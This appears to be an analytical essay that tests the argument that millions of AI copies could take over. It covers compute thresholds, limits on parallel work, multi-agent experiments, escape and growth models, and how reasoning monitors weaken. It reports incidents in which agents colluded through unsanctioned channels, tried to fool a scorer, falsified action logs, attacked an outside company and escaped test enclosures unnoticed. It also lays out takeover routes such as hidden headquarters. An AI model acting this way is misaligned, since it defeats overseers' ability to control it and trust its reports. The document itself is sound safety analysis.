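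Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument for a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can do it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so training compute still separates stronger models from weaker ones when both have the same budget.

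A regulator also has to worry about a model below the threshold that uses much more inference compute than the models above it. Ruiloba Portilla doesn't think inference scaling defeats the thresholds, but recommends accounting for it when setting them. By Ord's rule, for example, MIRI would have to lower the threshold for its ban to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to stop a model with 100 times the usual inference from matching one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, which can be especially effective for tasks such as hacking.

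DeepSeek's R1 seems to fit Ord's argument. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold, but matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. However, o1 also reasons at length, so longer thinking alone can't explain how R1 caught up. More efficient training probably helped. Anthropic used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which also suggests that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability for several reasons, including inference scaling.

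### Proposed changes to the rules

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) explains why it would be hard to fix this by adding a second threshold for inference compute. For most methods, nobody knows how performance grows with inference compute. It is also unclear where one run ends, since an agent can save its results for another agent to use later. Several people might run the same model on the same problem without knowing about one another. An agent that keeps learning from its work also blurs the distinction between training and inference.

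Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have been trained by their developers to reason at length. This would be simple to apply, but the rules would cover many more models. Regulators could also rely on tests for dangerous abilities that give models large inference budgets. The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do, but Ord says SB 53 doesn't allow this in California. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to take inference compute into account.

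In 2026 Caparelli Piochi proposed three additions to that code. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for a single call to the model, test for dangerous abilities at the largest budget they offer, and keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors when the use is high-risk. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a wide range of budgets and to compare old and new models at the same budgets.

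Testing at the largest available budget would fix the most obvious weakness of current tests. A declared limit on each call would do less, because customers can make as many calls as they can pay for. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, but an attempt could still use up to 30 million tokens in total. Caparelli Piochi accepts that nobody can enforce such a limit on an open-weight model, which people run on their own computers. For those models, the developer could only publish what it knows about how they perform at different budgets.

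Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience has shown that sequences of a certain length are very safe, regulators would allow slightly longer ones, and so on. This avoids the need to measure computation, but an agent near its limit could pass its unfinished work to a new copy. The rule would therefore have to count the actions of all the copies working on a project, which would require someone to identify them.

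## How far the work of many copies adds up

Premise 4 of the many-copies argument, that the copies' work adds up, is least certain for a single large project such as a takeover. The premise could fail even if every copy were as good as a skilled person, because it depends on parallelizability, the degree to which many workers can split up a piece of work, do the parts at the same time and usefully combine the results.

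### Steps that have to wait

Nobody can test a program before someone has written it. Computer engineers describe the effect of such dependencies with Amdahl's law. If *n* copies can share a fraction *p* of a job equally, and the rest has to happen one step at a time, then:

*speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)*

Suppose a job would take one copy 100 days, and 5% of it is strictly sequential. The copies can share 95 days of the work, but the other five days of work take five days however many copies there are:

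| Copies | Days to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 5.00 | 20.0 |

With 100 copies, the job takes about six days. Adding another 999,900 saves less than one more day. No number of copies can make the job go more than 20 times as fast. If half the job were sequential, copies could at most double the speed.

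Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job and copies that all run at the same speed. An operator with a million copies could take on a larger job or give most of them something else to do. Copies that ran ten times as fast would finish the sequential steps in half a day. The law is therefore a problem for Karnofsky's argument, which relies mostly on the number of copies, but much less of one for Amodei's, in which the copies are also much faster than people.

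### The cost of working together

Amdahl's law leaves out coordination. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 10,000 has about 50 million. A manager who deals with each worker separately needs only one line of communication per worker, but then the workers have to wait for the manager.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these losses in teams of one to five agents. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks. In the most parallel version, 18 tasks were independent, and in the most sequential, 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents divided up the tasks themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent.

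The self-organised agents edited the same files at the same time, overwrote each other's work and started tasks before the code they needed existed. Their median run failed 19 tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the work. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. But they lost less time to slow teammates, because a fast agent could pick up whatever was left. Even when the work was assigned in advance, teams on mostly sequential jobs used 5.8 times as many tokens on average for a 13% gain in speed.

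### Trammell's limit on research

Duplicated effort is especially wasteful in research, because two teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery, while two factories that make the same car still produce two cars. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds an economic argument on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He criticizes the standard models of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs that do AI research make progress faster and faster. Those models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

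Trammell finds this implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many there were, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology, and he includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology to divide and recombine their work. If current methods could use only 10,000 researchers on a problem, a million would get no more done than 10,000.

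Once AIs do the research, the number of researchers could grow very quickly. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit then doesn't matter, and the standard models are right.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
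3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

He doesn't say which case is most likely, because hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past.

Copies of an AI have a large advantage over people here because a new copy can start with the same parameters and background information as the others, and can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects this to cause a big one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. But today's copies think too much alike. He suggests that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, this similarity could slow their progress, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum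 mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, since a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

The model covers research, but much of what a large population of AIs might do isn't research. Ten thousand copies doing paid work for ten thousand customers don't duplicate one another's work. The limit matters more for Karnofsky's claim that the copies could multiply by finding ways to run more copies on the same hardware, because that is a research problem.

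AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines this limit with a standard economic formula:

*pace of progress = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

*C* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, and both equal 1 today. *ρ* describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If *ρ* is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace of research cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's, however much labour there is. Economists' estimates of *ρ* in other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

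Davidson thinks these estimates exaggerate the problem. Many come from manufacturing, and they cover only small changes in the ratio of labour to capital. AI researchers could design smaller and better experiments, and more efficient algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips. He considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely. At −0.2, extra labour can make progress at most 32 times as fast. A thousand times as much labour makes it about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast.

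### Mistakes that copies share

Thinking alike also makes it harder for copies to correct one another. If each forecaster in a group makes different mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels many of them out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. When every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation *r*, averaging *n* forecasts works as well as averaging this many independent ones:

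*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

A very large group of forecasters with a correlation of *r* is worth about 1 ÷ *r* independent forecasters. A million AI forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, while a large crowd of people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth five.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

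Those were different models, and copies of one model are probably even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

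An operator can reduce shared mistakes by giving copies different information or instructions. Shared mistakes also do little harm when answers can be checked. For example, if only one copy in a million finds a correct proof, that is enough as long as a proof checker confirms it. They do more harm to judgements that nobody can check in advance, such as how a government would react to an attack, because a million copies might all be confidently wrong in the same way.

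### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive evidence that a very large team can work comes from mathematics. In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. They showed that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls it one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems.

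According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started:

*10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours ≈ 100 agent-years*

This is a rough upper figure, because OpenAI moved many of the agents over from other problems partway through. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars. Credit is disputed because OpenAI started after hearing rumours about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

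To keep the agents from all doing the same thing, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they can fail, and it encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It then used its coding tool Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. People therefore did some of the coordination that a population of AIs acting alone would have to do itself.

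The agents didn't talk to one another much. They sent 2.7 million messages while producing about 130 billion tokens, or roughly three messages an hour per agent and one per 48,000 tokens. If each message went to a single agent, at most about 5% of the 50 million possible pairs ever exchanged one, so a team of this size evidently doesn't need every agent to talk to every other.

The case can't show how much the last 9,000 agents added, because OpenAI hasn't reported a run with fewer agents on the same problem. A thousand agents might have found the proof in a week or two, or might never have found it. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, or little more than half an agent-year of work. But OpenAI regarded that problem as easier, and it gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution to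 work from. It also switched them to a better-trained version of the model during the run, so some of the success may be due to the better model rather than the number of agents.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

Controlled experiments can separate these effects, though so far on a much smaller scale. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models. Each team got the same total computation as the single agent.

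The results depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, and the best kind of team scored 63%, against 35% for a single agent. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, while the teams used up their budgets discussing it. Teams were also 2% to 15% worse at fixing real software. Across all the tests, the average effect of using a team was almost zero.

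Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that debated without a leader did best with fewer. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of turns it needed. But each team shared only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, whereas OpenAI's agents used about 13 million each.

With larger budgets and clear feedback, communication can make a group much more effective than the same number of agents working separately. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and a shared log for posting their findings. Five communicating agents solved as many games as 33 independent ones, and three solved as many as 13. The model failed one game in all 64 solo attempts, but teams of five solved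 it 65% of the time.

Teams of five solved only 8% of games overall, and they used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents. When each agent had less than about 400,000 tokens, the independent agents did better. Agents that communicated also did no better than separate attempts on a set of command-line tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell whether they were making progress.

Trammell suggested giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see where extra agents stop helping. Four months later, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment close to what he proposed. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up chip software, developing an exploit for a browser flaw and formalising a proof. They ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model,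 and teams shared notes through a forum. An automatic scorer checked every submission.

Wang and colleagues tried very large teams on four tasks, and the score fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. On two of them, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best team's answer kept, beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. They also beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

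Part of the reason is that agents on the forum quickly copied whatever was working. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it makes a large one settle on a single approach too early. Separate teams keep several approaches going, much as OpenAI's groups did. The results for the largest teams are tentative, because Wang and colleagues ran each size only one to five times and the forum's index showed the largest teams only new and unread posts.

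Ordinary programming benefits less. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI models build whole programs, alone or with up to 20 helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, the helpers raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. With equal budgets, a single agent did at least as well as one with helpers.

Helpers made a bigger difference on hard tasks, but they helped newer models less. On one database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. Adding one sentence that told the lone agent to examine the program before starting to copy it raised its score to 75%. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 percentage points.

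Other studies also find that adding agents doesn't reliably improve results. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. The largest research team in *AutoScientists* (2026) was never the best. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) simulated a financial market with 100 agents and with 500. The larger number raised one design's realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0%, and the agents became more alike. A design that preserved the differences between agents improved from 82.9% to 85.3% with the same increase.

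That last comparison fits Trammell's model, since more agents could usefully take part when they were better organised. The best team size in these experiments therefore depends partly on how the agents are organised. Still, none of the controlled experiments supports the assumption that a hundred agents working on one problem get a hundred times as much done as one.

### Fewer copies that think for longer

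The reduction in copies that worried Kidd and Ord matters only to the extent that the lost copies would have been useful. In the earlier example of the 100-day job, 10,000 copies working separately would finish in 5.01 days under Amdahl's law. The operator could instead form 100 groups of 100, in which all the members attempt the same step at once and a checker keeps the best result. This cuts the effective number of workers by 99%, to 100, but the job takes 5.95 days, less than a day longer.

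This works only if the extra computation runs in parallel, because a chain of thought 100 times as long would turn the five sequential days into 500.

Davidson's formula gives a similar result for research. If *ρ* is −0.2, cutting a millionfold increase in research labour by Kidd's factor of 1,000 slows progress from about 24 times today's pace to about 10 times, a reduction by a factor of about 2.4 rather than 1,000. If huge numbers of copies add little to a project, losing most of them can't be a serious obstacle to it. The full thousandfold reduction applies when the copies have separate jobs, because each lost copy then leaves a job undone.

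The remaining copies may not make good use of the extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested questions that require several linked facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team at every budget except the smallest. Their explanation is that an agent's summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so information may be lost each time one agent passes work to another. Teams can catch up when the text is so long or confusing that a single agent can't use all of it.

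On open-ended problems, giving a single agent more time soon brings little improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent 12 hours instead of 6 on a machine-learning task, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total agent time, gained 5.4 points.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one long-running agent with four parallel agents on the same total budget. The four agents did better on three of four tasks, but no better on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. Both approaches levelled off because the agents kept building on their earlier attempts and made smaller and smaller changes. On a programming-contest problem, another 30 attempts per agent improved the score by less than 2%. Clearing the agents' memory and restarting them from the best solution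 so far improved it by 4.5% for a single agent and 9.2% for a team of four, at little more than half the cost.

For problems with a reliable score, a developer would probably do best with many small teams that restart from time to time. A million copies would make 100,000 teams of ten. These teams would be very productive working on 100,000 different problems, but much less so all working on the same one.

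## From a large population to the capacity to take over

A million productive copies have little power over people if each copy pursues only the task it was given, or if someone can switch off their hardware. The many-copies argument therefore also assumes that the copies coordinate on overthrowing humanity (premise 5), and that they can keep themselves running and use their numbers to acquire money, hardware and weapons (premise 6).

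### Income, allies and a safe place to run

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Companies would give AIs jobs in research, management and finance, and perhaps control of vehicles, robots and drones. Hostile AIs would mostly behave well during this period, since an isolated rebellion would fail and good behaviour would increase their numbers. He thinks the AIs' combined economy could become at least as large as the human one.

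The AIs' main weakness would be that most servers are in a few places, which people could attack or shut down. They would therefore need what Karnofsky calls a headquarters, a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. He suggests they might get people to hold it for them through persuasion, payment or threats, make a deal with a government, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. From there they could earn more money, expand and become strong enough that people would hesitate to attack them. AIs elsewhere could then join in.

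Karnofsky calls this speculative and offers it as a set of examples, so blocking one route doesn't refute him. But his own figures cast doubt on his suggestion that a headquarters could hold a huge population in a small space, possibly underground. He assumes each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed could run four such copies, so 300 million copies would need 75 million H100s. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

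A secret site with 100,000 H100s could run 400,000 of these copies. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the site would need about 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Better chips and software would shrink the site, but for now a company's existing data centre seems a much more plausible base than a hidden one.

### Bodies and warning signs

Karnofsky replies to the objection that AIs have no bodies by pointing out that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money online. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks software can't cause physical harm, but it is less convincing about what would happen after a takeover. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people provide nearly all of these. AIs that defeated humanity before they had enough robots to do this work would soon lose their hardware. The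 lack of bodies would therefore probably delay a takeover attempt rather than prevent it, and people would have some bargaining power in the meantime.

He also expects warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He says that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each meant to be isolated from the others. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

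There had been plenty of warning. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, dealt with the weakness it had found and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were communicating again.

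This supports Karnofsky's doubts, since OpenAI noticed a problem and responded but did too little. But the agents didn't get far enough to threaten anyone's survival, and OpenAI then let outside researchers study the records. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Costly inference would help by lengthening the time between a warning and the arrival of a large AI population.

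### Switches and defenders

People own the machines that the AIs run on and can turn them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AIs would find some way around it.

In the July incident, shutdown worked. Most of the important agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents' control probably stopped them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. But the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to hold on to hardware of their own. Shutdown also depends on someone knowing when to use it, and by 13 July the agents had been communicating for more than three days. OpenAI reports that they compromised more of its own systems after that date.

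Shutting down a whole fleet of AIs could also become very expensive, because it would cut off every business that depends on them. A developer can stop an experiment without much loss, but the more work AIs do, the more certain people will want to be before they turn them off. In Karnofsky's scenario, hostile AIs exploit this by keeping the evidence against them ambiguous.

One objection is that the defenders would have copies too. If many companies and governments run capable AIs, no single group of AIs should be able to defeat everyone else. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between human institutions doesn't help if the AIs on every side have goals different from people's and cooperate with one another. He thinks the important comparison is between the total resources of AIs and those of humans.

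That reply is right if nearly all AIs are hostile, but this is a much stronger version of premise 5 than the rest of the argument needs. Suppose only OpenAI's copies turned against people. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so everyone else had roughly six to nine times as much. A balance of power would then be a serious obstacle, at least if the other AIs were about as capable and their owners could redirect them quickly.

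Longer thinking should usually help the side with more chips. Kidd argues in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that even if one state steals a rival's best model, the state with more chips and electricity can get more out of it. Defenders with a large fleet could also search their own software for flaws for far longer than a small group of escaped copies could. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed or haven't yet repaired.

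The defenders' copies also have to be trustworthy. METR's investigators relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Sol was one of the models OpenAI had been running in the experiments. Nothing suggests that these copies tried to protect the others, but METR found that they were often unreliable. If two companies come to own most of the world's computing power, as Patel predicts, defenders will have fewer independent models to choose from.

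### Whether copies share an aim

Copies of one model can have opposing tasks, such as when one looks for flaws in a program that another is protecting. Premise 5 requires the copies to share an aim that matters more to them than these tasks, or to acquire one when they meet.

The July incident is the best evidence so far that copies can acquire a shared goal. The agents started with separate tasks, some of which were impossible because of faults in the test. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks then worked together on this, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

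The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent assigned hundreds of pieces of work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack necessary context. METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something. Other agents looked for those with little of their budget left and pressed them to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful and because they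 were generally inclined to help their peers.

All this is hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own score, so the incident makes premise 5 more plausible than it was in 2022, when Karnofsky assumed it. But the group's aim was to pass a test, and the agents shared that aim because they faced the same difficulty. An agent whose work was going well would have had much less reason to join. Copies doing thousands of unrelated jobs wouldn't share such an aim unless training had given them one.

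The agents didn't always coordinate well, either. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes fell into conflict. Early on they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer would accept, but they shared a mistaken belief that it would also check how they had got them, and they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, so by METR's account the agents could have just submitted the answers.

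In September 2026, Anthropic published weak evidence against premise 5 in an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic found no coordination and no goals beyond the assigned task. The evidence is weak because each run involved only one copy, which had no other copies to join. The incidents do show that AIs can do harm while pursuing only the task they were given.

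Copies of a model with identical parameters can reach different judgements, even about a question of fact. During the most serious incident, a copy of Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic showed other copies the same pieces of evidence without the history leading up to them, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

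### Inside and outside the fleet

As Kidd and Ord argue, a stolen model that has to think at length is of little use without a large fleet of computers to run it. Ord considers a case in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times more inference. Most of the expense would then come from running the model, and a thief would still have to pay it. For the same reason, he expects open-weight models to become somewhat less dangerous.

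Kidd adds that a limit on how much data can leave a data centre, one proposed defence against theft, would be harder to enforce for such models because they may have fewer parameters. But he thinks fewer groups could use a stolen model at full strength, so he is less worried that one reckless group could cause a disaster alone.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 gives a rough idea of the difference that hardware makes. It implies about 15 human-equivalent workers per H100, on tasks the AI can do:

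| H100-equivalents | Usual computation | 100 times as much on 5% of tasks | 100 times as much on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15,000 workers | 2,500 | 150 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 250,000 | 15,000 |
| 480,000 (OpenAI's inference chips in 2025) | 7 million | 1.2 million | 70,000 |

An escaped AI with 1,000 H100s could do the work of a small town if each task needed only the usual amount of computation. If every task needed 100 times as much, it could do the work of a medium-sized company with 150 workers, which is far too few for Karnofsky's argument. That is still plenty for the thief in Ord's exception, who needs only a few very good answers. Longer thinking increases the danger from such a thief, because more models become good enough if their user has enough computing power to let them think for longer.

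AIs that stay in their developer's fleet don't face this limit, because the developer has already bought the chips and pays for the long reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI gave some agents enough computation to run for many days, and the agents used much of it on their own project without having to steal hardware.

The developer can watch AIs inside its fleet and switch them off, whereas AIs outside it can hide from the developer but must find their own hardware. If inference requires a lot of computation, escape becomes much less attractive, while attempting a takeover from inside the fleet remains almost as attractive as before. This should shift attention from theft towards what a developer's own copies do with the computation they receive.

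### How cooperation could create a threshold for growth

Escaped copies would keep losing hardware as people found them or cut off their access, so they would have to keep gaining more. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled this with an idea from animal ecology called the strong Allee effect. When cooperation matters enough, a small population dies out while a larger one of the same species grows. In an early study of the benefits of grouping, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

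In the model, a population of *N* AIs makes repeated attempts to gain resources for more members. During each attempt it loses a fraction *μ* of its members, and a successful attempt adds an average of *κ* new members for each existing one:

*change in population = N × (κ × chance of success − μ)*

The population grows if the chance of success is greater than *μ* ÷ *κ*. If the AIs work separately, each one's chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are. Doubling the population then doubles both gains and losses, so whether it grows or shrinks depends only on how capable each AI is.

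If they work together, the chance of success rises with the size of the group. Let *p*₀ be the chance for a group of size *N*₀ that someone has tested. Crawley and Tanaka assume that:

*chance of success = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)*

*β* measures how much collaboration helps. In their example it is 0.035, which means that doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, for instance from 90% to 88%. A group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. The size at which growth begins is:

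*16 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^(1 ÷ 0.035) ≈ 463*

A developer that tested 16 agents would see the population die out, while a population of 500 copies of the same agent could keep growing. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that developers should increase the size of their agent populations gradually, test larger groups in controlled conditions before deploying them, and repeat the tests for every new model. They point out that OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on one problem, but its published results on hacking-related tasks cover teams of at most 16.

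The threshold of 463 is illustrative and very sensitive to the model's assumptions. If collaboration helped half as much, the threshold would be about 13,400. If people removed hostile agents twice as fast, it would be about 1.7 million. The model may therefore be more useful as an argument for good detection than for predicting a particular number.

It also generously assumes that hardware never becomes scarce, that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, and that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. Experiments with large teams give little support to the last assumption, and Crawley and Tanaka consider bottlenecks as an alternative.

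The most important assumption is probably that a single success brings in new members in proportion to the existing population. That makes sense if the group discovers something that every member can use separately. But if a success gave access to one fixed stock of hardware, gains would be limited while losses kept rising with the population, so growth would eventually stop however well the AIs cooperated.

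Crawley and Tanaka don't discuss inference that needs more computation, but their model shows why it could matter a great deal. If each copy needs more computation, the same captured hardware supports fewer new copies, so *κ* falls. In their example, gains after a success are five times the usual losses. Doubling the computation each copy needs would raise the threshold to 1.7 million, as would doubling the rate of removal. If each copy needed five times as much computation, even a group that succeeded every time could only replace its losses, so although longer thinking might make success more likely, it couldn't make up for the extra computation.

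This protection, too, applies only outside the fleet. A developer that launches thousands of agents has already supplied the population and the hardware. If those agents could later spread to other people's machines, they might start above the threshold without having grown.

Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold. Finding out would require measuring how success changes with group size, which no one has yet done for large groups.

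### What written reasoning shows

Kidd also hoped that inference scaling would make dangerous plans easier to notice, because models would do more of their thinking in writing that people and other AIs can read. This hope depended on developers not adopting models that reason in some form other than language. He also expected reinforcement learning on written reasoning to make models safer, but later withdrew that view.

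The July incident partly supports him. The investigators were able to work out why the agents had joined the attack by reading the agents' written reasoning. Some agents were very interested in falsifying the records of their actions but didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning. But nobody used that reasoning to stop the agents in time, and reading it afterwards took the investigators six days and about $400,000 worth of computation.

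More recent evidence is less encouraging. AISI has been testing how easily monitors can catch new models doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI to review another's actions and written reasoning, so this safeguard weakens when the reasoning becomes less informative.

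Part of the problem is that GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier models without written reasoning, which AISI also measured. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the research, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still difficult for them when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

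AISI also tested whether models could escape a weak simulated enclosure without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs. It succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

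Visible reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which relied on written reasoning, would have missed the most serious of its four incidents because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Other monitors, which could block actions as they happened, reliably caught the same behaviour. Checking a model's actions as well as its reasoning therefore seems much safer than relying on its reasoning alone.

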